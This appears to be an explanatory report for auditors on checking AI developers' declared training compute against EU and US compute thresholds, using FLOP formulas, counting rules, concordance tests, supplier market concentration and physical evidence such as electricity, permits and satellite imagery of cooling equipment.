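# Verifying reported training compute and detecting supplier collusion in AI compute markets

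## Who must declare training compute, and who sells it

Since 2023, several governments have used the amount of computation used to train an AI model to decide whether it falls under their strictest rules. The developer, the firm that trained the model, reports this figure and has an interest in how high it is. Suppliers hold much of the evidence that could confirm or contradict it. They are the small group of firms that make AI chips and their memory, or rent out access to them through data centres.

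Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations performed per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, and on that analogy FLOP/s is the car's speed. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in a well-run training job, would need about 790 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such chips would need about 29 days.

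A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Lawmakers like such thresholds for practical reasons. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, notes that developers can estimate training compute before training starts, that it rises with cost, so small firms and universities mostly fall below the threshold, and that outsiders can check it without seeing the model's proprietary details. Training compute also tracks capability, at least roughly. Across a wide range of sizes, models trained with more compute have predicted text more accurately, though performance on any one task is much harder to predict from compute.

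Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold predicts risk poorly. Better data, better algorithms and extra computation at the time of use can all make a smaller model more capable than a larger predecessor. Supporters of thresholds concede much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. The dispute changes little for an auditor, because legal duties depend on the threshold whether or not it predicts risk well.

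### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed duties now in force. It regulates "providers", usually the developers, of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sets a fairly low compute threshold. According to the law firm Steptoe's page *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

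The most important threshold is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. The Commission can amend the figure as technology changes. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, arguing that the lower threshold catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Under *Recital 111*, cumulative compute includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the rules for counting each can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold.

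The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of the developer knowing that it will, whichever comes first. Developers can know early because training takes considerable planning and they allocate computing resources in advance, according to Recital 112 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins.

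The notification must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the requirement, but Article 52 does not list that information. Erben and colleagues suggest the training duration, the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation (the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training operations) and the model's basic architecture, which together would let someone else recalculate the training compute. A developer may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but that argument concerns the model's characteristics and does not dispute the compute figure.

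A developer that reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP must send the Commission evidence, but one that puts its own total at 0.9 × 10^25 does not have to notify it. The Commission may therefore never see an understated total, the kind of false figure it most needs to catch, unless it asks. The Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using other criteria such as the number of users and the quality or size of the training data. A model with a low compute figure can still be designated this way, but it is not automatically presumed to have systemic risk, so the Commission has to make the case itself.

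The Act's other source of figures is the technical documentation that Article 53 requires from providers of general-purpose models. Under Annex XI, it must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time and, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, energy consumption. An auditor can compare the energy figure with the compute figure. The provider keeps the documentation and hands it over on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk, so the AI Office may have no file to request for an openly released model with a declared total just under 10^25 FLOP.

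### What the AI Office can do with a figure it doubts

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only engage informally with developers. After that date, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, "the office can compel." The first step is a request for information under *Article 91* (European Commission). The Commission may ask for the Article 53 documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance, which could include training logs, cloud invoices and chip inventories. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts. The panel can ask the Commission to send such a request to support the panel's own work. The Commission has also opened whistleblower and complaints tools, so an employee can be the first to question a reported figure.

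If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, allows the Office to appoint independent experts and to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists corrective steps and fines among the Office's further powers. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that refusing an information request is punishable on its own. A misleading answer is too, which gives a developer a reason not to understate its training compute.

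These powers apply to the provider of the model, and Article 91 contains no matching power over the cloud company that hosted the training run or the firm that sold the chips. The AI Office can demand the developer's cloud invoices, but the copies then come from the party under investigation. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Act gives legal authority to obtain cloud providers' data, and they expect cloud firms to resist on grounds of client confidentiality.

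It is unclear whether recent amendments have closed the gap. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the 2026 amending law lets the Office carry out on-site inspections. A more detailed account on the legal news site Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, places that power in the rules for AI systems, the products built on models. The Office has not yet publicly tested whether an inspector who enters a company's premises over its chatbot could also examine the training records of the underlying model.

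The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, the date given in both Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Borak (2026) reported the requests for the news service MLex on the 26th. According to Borak, more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also covered copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, citing Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, also lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

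None of these published accounts mentions training compute, so there is no public example yet of the Office challenging a compute figure. The omission is understandable after a summer of security incidents at AI companies. Mätzler adds that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead recipients. According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about an AI system, but it risks the full fine if it ignores a request about a general-purpose model.

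### The United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold anywhere. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. It also called for companies that acquired or possessed very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power, a requirement that later laws have mostly dropped. Those reports would have given the government a separate figure to compare with the developers' own. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to inspect books and records. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reporting in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final.

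In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which combined a compute threshold with duties on the operators of large clusters, but the governor vetoed it. Operators would have had to collect identifying information about customers buying enough compute to train a covered model. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not require them to publish a FLOP count, and each developer determines for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. The attorney general can seek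 penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but would have to use general investigative powers to establish how much compute a developer used, since the statute creates no special procedure for inspecting training records.

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law. Its main duties depend on the 10^26-operation threshold and the $500 million revenue test. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may eventually question a compute figure, though the Act's duties concern safety frameworks and incidents.

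| Law | Status, October 2026 | Main threshold | Must the developer state a figure? | Power to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, in documentation and, above the threshold, in a notification | AI Office, through the developer only |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Reporting rule never became final | Federal inspection powers, now moot for this purpose |
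| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 operations | No | No dedicated power; attorney general can sue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations | No | New state office; no dedicated compute audit |

Only the EU gives a public body the explicit power to demand evidence for a developer's reported training compute. The American state laws rely on developers' own statements about whether the laws apply to them.

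### The firms that sell compute

A developer that wants ten thousand chips for a month has few suppliers to choose from. Accelerator designers, chiefly Nvidia, design the processors that do the arithmetic and pay a foundry, or contract chip manufacturer, to make them. The foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside it to supply data fast enough, and SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The finished accelerators go into data centres. Some of these belong to developers, and many belong to the large clouds (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) or to smaller clouds that specialise in renting out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda.

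The standard measure of how concentrated such a market is, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in it:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines class markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Counterpoint Research estimates that SK hynix had 62% of high-bandwidth memory shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%, which gives an index of 62² + 21² + 17² = 4,574. SK hynix's share contributes most of that total, but if Samsung took ten percentage points from SK hynix, the index would fall only to 3,874, still more than twice the US threshold.

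The table applies the same method to the other layers. It uses TrendForce's estimates for foundries, Synergy Research Group's for cloud services, and a range for accelerators that includes Epoch AI's estimate of installed computing capacity. These analysts' estimates are mostly from 2025 and go out of date quickly in a market growing this fast. Where the smaller firms' shares are missing, the HHI shown is a minimum.

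| Layer | Leading shares | Date | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, GPUs sold to data centres | Nvidia about 90% | 2025 | At least 8,100 |
| Accelerators, all AI computing capacity | Nvidia over 60%; Google and Amazon much of the rest | Around the end of 2025 | At least 3,600 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% | Second quarter 2025 | 4,574 |
| Foundry, all contract chip-making | TSMC 70%, Samsung 7%, SMIC 5% | Second quarter 2025 | About 5,000 |
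| Cloud infrastructure, all uses | Amazon 30%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | Second quarter 2025 | About 1,500 to 1,600 |
| Smaller GPU clouds | No reliable breakdown | – | – |

The two accelerator rows differ by thousands of points even though they describe the same industry. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, so whether those chips count as part of the market depends on whether a buyer could realistically use them instead of Nvidia's. The cloud row is too broad because it covers every kind of cloud service, including ordinary storage and web hosting, while a developer who needs a large block of connected GPUs has far fewer providers to choose from.

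Listing the layers in separate rows also hides the ties between them. Google designs accelerators, runs a cloud and trains its own models, so it is both a supplier and a developer. Nvidia owns shares in its customer CoreWeave. CoreWeave reported that Microsoft, itself a cloud company, provided 62% of its revenue in 2024. These ties are not improper, but an investigator who wants an independent record from a supplier should first check how independent that supplier is.

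### Two problems for an investigator

The first is a single developer misstating its training compute, whether through a deliberate lie, a convenient counting rule or an honest mistake. The AI Office can require the developer to explain its figure. Checking that explanation requires evidence the developer did not produce. Suppliers have some of the best evidence because they know how many chips they delivered and how many GPU-hours (one chip in use or reserved for one hour) they billed.

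The second problem is collusion, an agreement or understanding between firms to coordinate instead of acting independently. Parallel conduct is similar behaviour by rivals, with or without an agreement. Two cloud companies that raise GPU prices in the same week may have made a deal, or may both be responding to a price increase from Nvidia, and the law treats the two cases very differently. Suppliers could coordinate on prices or on how much capacity they release. They could also coordinate on what they report, with each other or with a developer. If a cloud company agrees to understate usage in its records to fit a customer's compute declaration, the regulator receives two matching but false documents.

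## Recomputing the declared figure

A compute declaration is the training compute figure, with supporting information, that a developer gives a regulator. An investigator can begin to check it by repeating the arithmetic. Two standard formulas estimate training compute, one from the chips and one from the model. They share no inputs, so a false number in one usually makes the results disagree. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives both formulas and allows developers to use either, or another method.

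### The hardware-based formula

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran, in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilisation. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the cluster had several types of chip, H is their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

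The product of the first two terms is GPU-hours multiplied by 3,600. One of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The 50% is an assumption, and at 35% the same GPU-hours would give 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Utilisation is usually the weakest input. Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. It also has several definitions. The formula counts only useful operations, but monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip was busy, which can be close to 100% even when the chip does only a third of the arithmetic it could. Some engineers also count operations that the chip repeats to save memory, which gives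 a higher figure.

Peak speed depends on the number format. Chips can do arithmetic with 32, 16 or 8 bits per number, and each halving of the bits typically doubles the peak. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the developer has to use the peak for the format it trained in. If it trained with 8-bit numbers and measured its utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but put the 16-bit peak into the formula, it would declare half the true total.

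### The parameter-based formula

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the values a model learns during training. D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model is trained on. The formula applies to dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models.

The 6 comes from the two passes a computer makes for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4. If the developer freezes some parameters, so that training leaves them unchanged, those parameters take 4 operations per token instead of 6.

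A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. Erben and colleagues therefore count only the active parameters, those used for a given token. For a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, trained on 15 trillion tokens, training compute is 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. This is well below the EU's 10^25 threshold. An auditor who mistakenly used the total would get 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly accuse the developer of hiding most of its training compute. The formula in the Commission's annex does use the total number of parameters, but the annex offers it only for dense models.

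Mistakes with D can be larger still. D is the number of tokens processed, so each token counts once for every pass the developer makes through the data. In another of the Commission's examples, a model is trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which makes D about 10 trillion.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that relates the tokens in a text to one another and takes more compute as the text gets longer. This omission barely matters at ordinary lengths, but Erben and colleagues advise a more detailed calculation if training happens mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The Commission's test for when the short formula is safe is less useful. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which would be true of a model with a billion parameters on any text it is likely to be given.

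Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, covers any training technique, and reveals less about the model's design. Its drawback is that it counts total GPU-hours without breaking them down by activity. If the law counts some activities and excludes others, only the parameter-based method can separate them reliably, unless the developer ran them on separate machines.

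### What counts as training

Both formulas depend on which operations are counted, and there is no agreed definition. The Commission uses two. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, it counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

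It is unclear whether the Commission revised its guidelines on general-purpose models in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update from July, dates them to 18 July 2026 in one passage and to 28 April 2026 in another. It describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text and mentions no change to the compute annex. An auditor should confirm which version applied on the date of the declaration before relying on the 2025 text.

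Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose the main alternative to the Commission's approach in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count all the computation a developer uses while developing a model, with a few exemptions. The table compares their rules with the Commission's and with those that Erben and colleagues proposed.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
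|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public | Excluded if other models could reuse the data | Counts |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
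| Discarded runs and experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Repeating operations to save memory | Excluded | Absent from the parameter-based formula | Counts |
| Combining existing models | Adds their compute together | Depends on the method of combination | Counts, except for free open models from others |

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and learns from scores given to them. These stages used to take a very small share of training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning stage for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The Chinese company DeepSeek, however, put roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model into later training to improve its reasoning. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip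 detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, but reinforcement learning can now reach that limit on its own.

**Synthetic data** is training data produced by a model. The Commission counts the forward passes that generated it, including those for rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for data that another developer could reuse, although they acknowledge that Recital 111 of the Act suggests counting it.

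In **distillation**, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Casper and colleagues consider this a serious loophole. They note that DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for its V3 model, but this figure left out the training of R1, which had taught V3 some of its abilities.

**Discarded runs and repeated operations.** Developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best. Erben and colleagues regard the abandoned versions as research that benefits the whole field, while Casper and colleagues treat them as part of the work of producing the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, excludes discarded runs in its measurement guidance. Erben and colleagues build on that guidance, but Casper and colleagues argue that it would let developers strategically omit much of their work.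 Casper and colleagues also object to its exclusion of recomputation, in which chips repeat part of the forward pass instead of storing the intermediate results. Full recomputation adds roughly one forward pass for every token, which raises the operations per parameter from 6 to 8.

Most of these disputes stem from disagreement about what a threshold should measure. An abandoned experiment is irrelevant if the threshold stands for what a particular model can do, but belongs in the total if the threshold is meant to identify developers with the resources to build dangerous models, or to resist manipulation. The broad rule is also easier to audit, because its figure is close to the total computation the developer's chips performed. Under the narrower rules, an auditor who starts from total GPU-hours has to subtract the excluded work, and can usually identify it only from the developer's own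 labels.

### Crossing the threshold by choosing a rule

A hypothetical example shows how much these rules can matter. A developer trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also uses a model of the same size to generate 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, most of which it throws away. Generating data requires only the forward pass, so this takes 2 × 100 billion × 8 trillion, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

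Under the Commission's guidelines, the total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer has to notify. The proposal by Erben and colleagues would leave out the synthetic data, giving 9.0 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the developer had also used 3 × 10^24 on a teacher model and 1.5 × 10^24 on abandoned runs, Casper and colleagues would count both, for a total of 1.51 × 10^25.

The developer can also get below the threshold while following the Commission's rules. Publicly accessible synthetic data do not count, because nobody can reliably tell them from other public data, and the annex sets no deadline for publishing them. By releasing its dataset, the developer can subtract 1.6 × 10^24 and declare 9.0 × 10^24 for the same model. Casper and colleagues anticipate a similar tactic, where a developer releases a half-finished model to the public and then leaves out the compute used to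 train it. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the model being assessed.

The differences are even larger for combined models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest of the ten, so the total stays at 10^25 FLOP, though they concede that developers could hide compute this way. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train all the weights that went into the new model, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

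The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer should document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. A declared total of 9.0 × 10^24 could mean a true total of up to 1.17 × 10^25, and any declared total above about 7.7 × 10^24 could come from a model over the threshold. The margin exists because developers often have to make the estimate before training ends. It covers only honest uncertainty, so a developer that knew its total was 1.17 × 10^25 could not use it to report less.

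### A worked example: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, for outsiders to apply both formulas. It trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware-based formula uses the 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours given in Meta's model card. At the 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the GPUs could have performed at most 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. Dividing 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by that maximum gives an implied utilisation of about 35%.

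The implied utilisation is well within the usual range but below the 38% to 43% that Meta's technical paper reports, depending on the cluster's configuration. Part of the gap comes from the short formula. Erben and colleagues' more detailed calculation, which includes attention, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% more, which raises the implied utilisation to 37%.

The remaining gap probably comes from what the GPU-hours include. Engineers measure utilisation while training is running normally, but a total of GPU-hours can also include start-up, saving copies of the model, restarts after a fault, and later training stages. If utilisation averaged 41% during normal running, these other activities must have taken about a tenth of the hours, or 3 million. Faults alone are unlikely to account for that many, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures during the Llama 3 runs reduced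 utilisation by only about 1%. Meta published a single total of GPU-hours for the model, so an outsider can't tell how many hours went to each of the other activities, but a regulator could ask for the breakdown.

An auditor who put Meta's reported utilisation directly into the hardware-based formula would get between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10% to 25% above the parameter-based result. The length of the run is also plausible, since 30.84 million GPU-hours on Meta's 16,384 chips is about 78 days and large training runs usually take two to four months.

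None of this affects the model's legal position, because every estimate is far above the 10^25 threshold. For a model declared at 9 × 10^24, the same 25% difference could put the actual figure over it.

### How large a gap is suspicious

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates from every developer and compare them, a test they call concordance. They used the research institute Epoch AI's database to compare the estimates for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite an earlier comparison that found a difference of at most a factor of 2, though the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. On this evidence, honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, and given the standard deviation, a slightly larger gap would probably not be unusual.

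At the other extreme, they regard a gap of more than a factor of 10 as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. They give no rule for the range between 2 and 10, where most of the difficult cases would fall. A gap of that size calls for an explanation, and the first thing to look for is a wrong input. Several common mistakes have recognisable sizes:

| Mistake or omission | Effect on the estimate | What settles it |
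|---|---|---|
| Peak speed for the wrong number format | Usually a factor of 2 | Number format used at each stage |
| Share of time busy used as utilisation | Often a factor of 2 to 3 | Measured tokens per second |
| Total parameters used in place of active ones | A factor of 15 in the mixture-of-experts example above | Architecture specification |
| Size of dataset used in place of tokens processed | A factor equal to the number of repetitions | Training configuration |
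| GPU-hours that include other work | Varies | Job records |
| GPU-hours missing from a second site or cloud | Varies | List of all clusters and contracts |

A tenfold gap means that something in the developer's file is wrong, but it does not prove that the developer meant to deceive, because some of these mistakes can cause a larger gap on their own.

The direction of the gap also helps identify its cause. If the hardware-based estimate is much higher, the chips did work that the parameter-based estimate leaves out, such as reinforcement learning, abandoned runs or training another model. If the parameter-based estimate is much higher, GPU-hours are probably missing. The clearest warning is an implied utilisation outside the normal range. Suppose a developer reports enough tokens and parameters for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its reported GPU-hours could supply at most 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Those figures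 imply 75% utilisation, well above the 60% that Erben and colleagues give as the usual upper limit.

The same range allows a quick test when only GPU-hours are available. To reach 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, a developer needs about 4.7 million H100-hours at 60% utilisation, 8 million at 35% and 14 million at 20%. A project that used 3 million hours is almost certainly below the threshold. A developer that used 20 million hours and declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have to show either very poor utilisation or a lot of excluded work.

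Near the threshold, however, even a small gap can put a developer on the wrong side. A developer that trains with 1.2 × 10^25 in total but declares 9 × 10^24 has understated its total by a factor of only 1.33, less than the average difference between honest estimates. A test set at a factor of 10 would catch only developers that conceal most of their training. Erben and colleagues would settle threshold cases by averaging the two estimates, but they name the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. For estimates of 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just above 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just below it.

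Concordance also cannot detect some fraud at any cut-off, because the developer supplies all the inputs. A developer that reduces both its reported tokens and GPU-hours by a quarter will submit two estimates that still agree. Erben and colleagues accept this limit and suggest adding further estimates, such as one based on energy consumption. The developer would then have to falsify those figures to match as well.

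### Documents to request from the developer

The following list combines the documentation that Erben and colleagues recommend, the assumptions that the Commission expects developers to record, and the itemised accounts that Casper and colleagues propose. It is reasonable to accept totals and averages for the largest clusters, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips one fails about every half hour, and nobody could usefully read the individual logs.

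- **Clusters:** the number and type of chips at each training stage, their location and owner, and the dates of use.
- **GPU-hours:** the total for the whole project, divided by stage, with abandoned runs, experiments and other work shown separately.
- **Utilisation:** the measured average for each stage, its definition, the number format, the peak speed assumed and the tokens processed per second.
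- **Architecture:** total and active parameters, and any parameters frozen during a stage.
- **Training data:** tokens processed at each stage, the number of repetitions and the distribution of text lengths.
- **Synthetic data:** the model that generated them, the number of tokens generated and kept, and, for any dataset excluded as public, where and when it became available.
- **Other models involved:** teachers, reward models, and any model whose weights the developer reused or merged, with the training compute of each.
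- **Calculation:** both estimates with their formulas, the uncertainty of each, and a list of every excluded activity with its approximate compute and the reason for leaving it out.
- **Plans made before training:** the compute budget, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest durations considered, to compare with the final figures.

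## Checking the figure against physical and public evidence

The developer supplies every input to the comparison of the two formulas. A training run also leaves evidence that the developer doesn't control, such as electricity use, buildings, cooling equipment and chip sales. An investigator can gather much of this evidence without asking the developer or its suppliers, but it is coarse, and most of it measures a site's capacity rather than its actual use. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to other checks.

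### Electricity

The investigator divides the energy a site used during the run by the power each GPU needs. This gives GPU-hours, which go into the hardware-based formula.

The power per GPU has to include the server around the chip and the cooling. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents its database of AI models, multiplies the chip's rated power by a server overhead and by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total consumption to the power that reaches the computing equipment. For an H100, this is 700 watts × 1.82 × 1.08, or about 1.4 kW.

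Suppose a site uses 40 GWh during a run:

40,000,000 kWh ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 28.6 million GPU-hours

At 35% to 40% of the H100's peak 16-bit throughput, this gives roughly 3.6 to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The run is a little smaller than the one for Llama 3.1 405B, whose GPU-hours would have used about 43 GWh at the same power per GPU.

Chips rarely draw their full rated power, because they spend part of their time waiting for data. If the actual draw is 80% of the rated draw, each GPU-hour takes only 1.12 kWh, so the same 40 GWh supplies 35.7 million GPU-hours and the range rises to about 4.5 to 5.1 × 10^25. An investigator who assumes full power will underestimate the training compute. In its work on data centres, Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers, which would lower the original range to about 3.2 to 3.6 × 10^25. Together, these assumptions can change the estimate by a factor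 of 1.6, even when the investigator knows the chip type and number format. Training in 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would double the estimate.

By the same arithmetic, a run that just reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 35% utilisation uses about 11 GWh.

Finding the energy figure is often the hardest part. Filings with utilities and grid operators tend to give the capacity a customer has requested, in megawatts, but the formula needs the energy it used, in megawatt-hours. Some sites barely appear in grid records. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis built by Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), is the largest that Epoch AI tracks. According to the data firm Cleanview, the local utility was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW in May 2025, before xAI had made a final request. A year later the site was running entirely on its own gas turbines across the state border in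 Mississippi. Erben and colleagues suggest corporate environmental reports as another source of energy data, but these would have to be detailed enough to isolate a training run.

Even an exact energy figure doesn't show what the electricity was used for. If a third of the 40 GWh went to answering users' questions, the first estimate falls to between 2.4 and 2.7 × 10^25. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would be difficult to distinguish training from other work by power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to hide the training. A company has fewer ways to hide training, but it doesn't need them if outsiders can't tell its workloads apart.

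### Permits and imagery

Data centres keep diesel generators for backup power, and in the United States these normally require an air-quality permit. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application often includes blueprints and the owner's name. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its data-centre database, treats the generators' total capacity as a guide to a site's peak power, but warns that the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to run at full load. Permits also describe plans, which can change. At Colossus 2, Cleanview found a permit for 41 permanent turbines totalling about 1.2 GW, while satellite images from mid-May 2026 showed an estimated 59 mobile and semi-permanent turbines totalling about 1.3 GW.

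Satellite images show what a company has actually built. The most useful thing in them is the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates the capacity of each from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates the power available to the computing equipment:

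IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI's model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling for a Google building in Omaha from its seven cooling towers, each with two fans, which almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. Epoch AI has been able to compare the model with a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and the estimates were nearly exact in both. Based on product specifications, an estimate could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, but Epoch AI has not seen an error that large. Its analysis suggests that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building that size. The model can't be used on standard Amazon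 buildings because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Converting power to computing capacity also requires an assumption about the type of chip. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. Thermal images, sometimes taken by drones, help it establish when a site began operating, but chips give off heat whether they are training a model or serving one.

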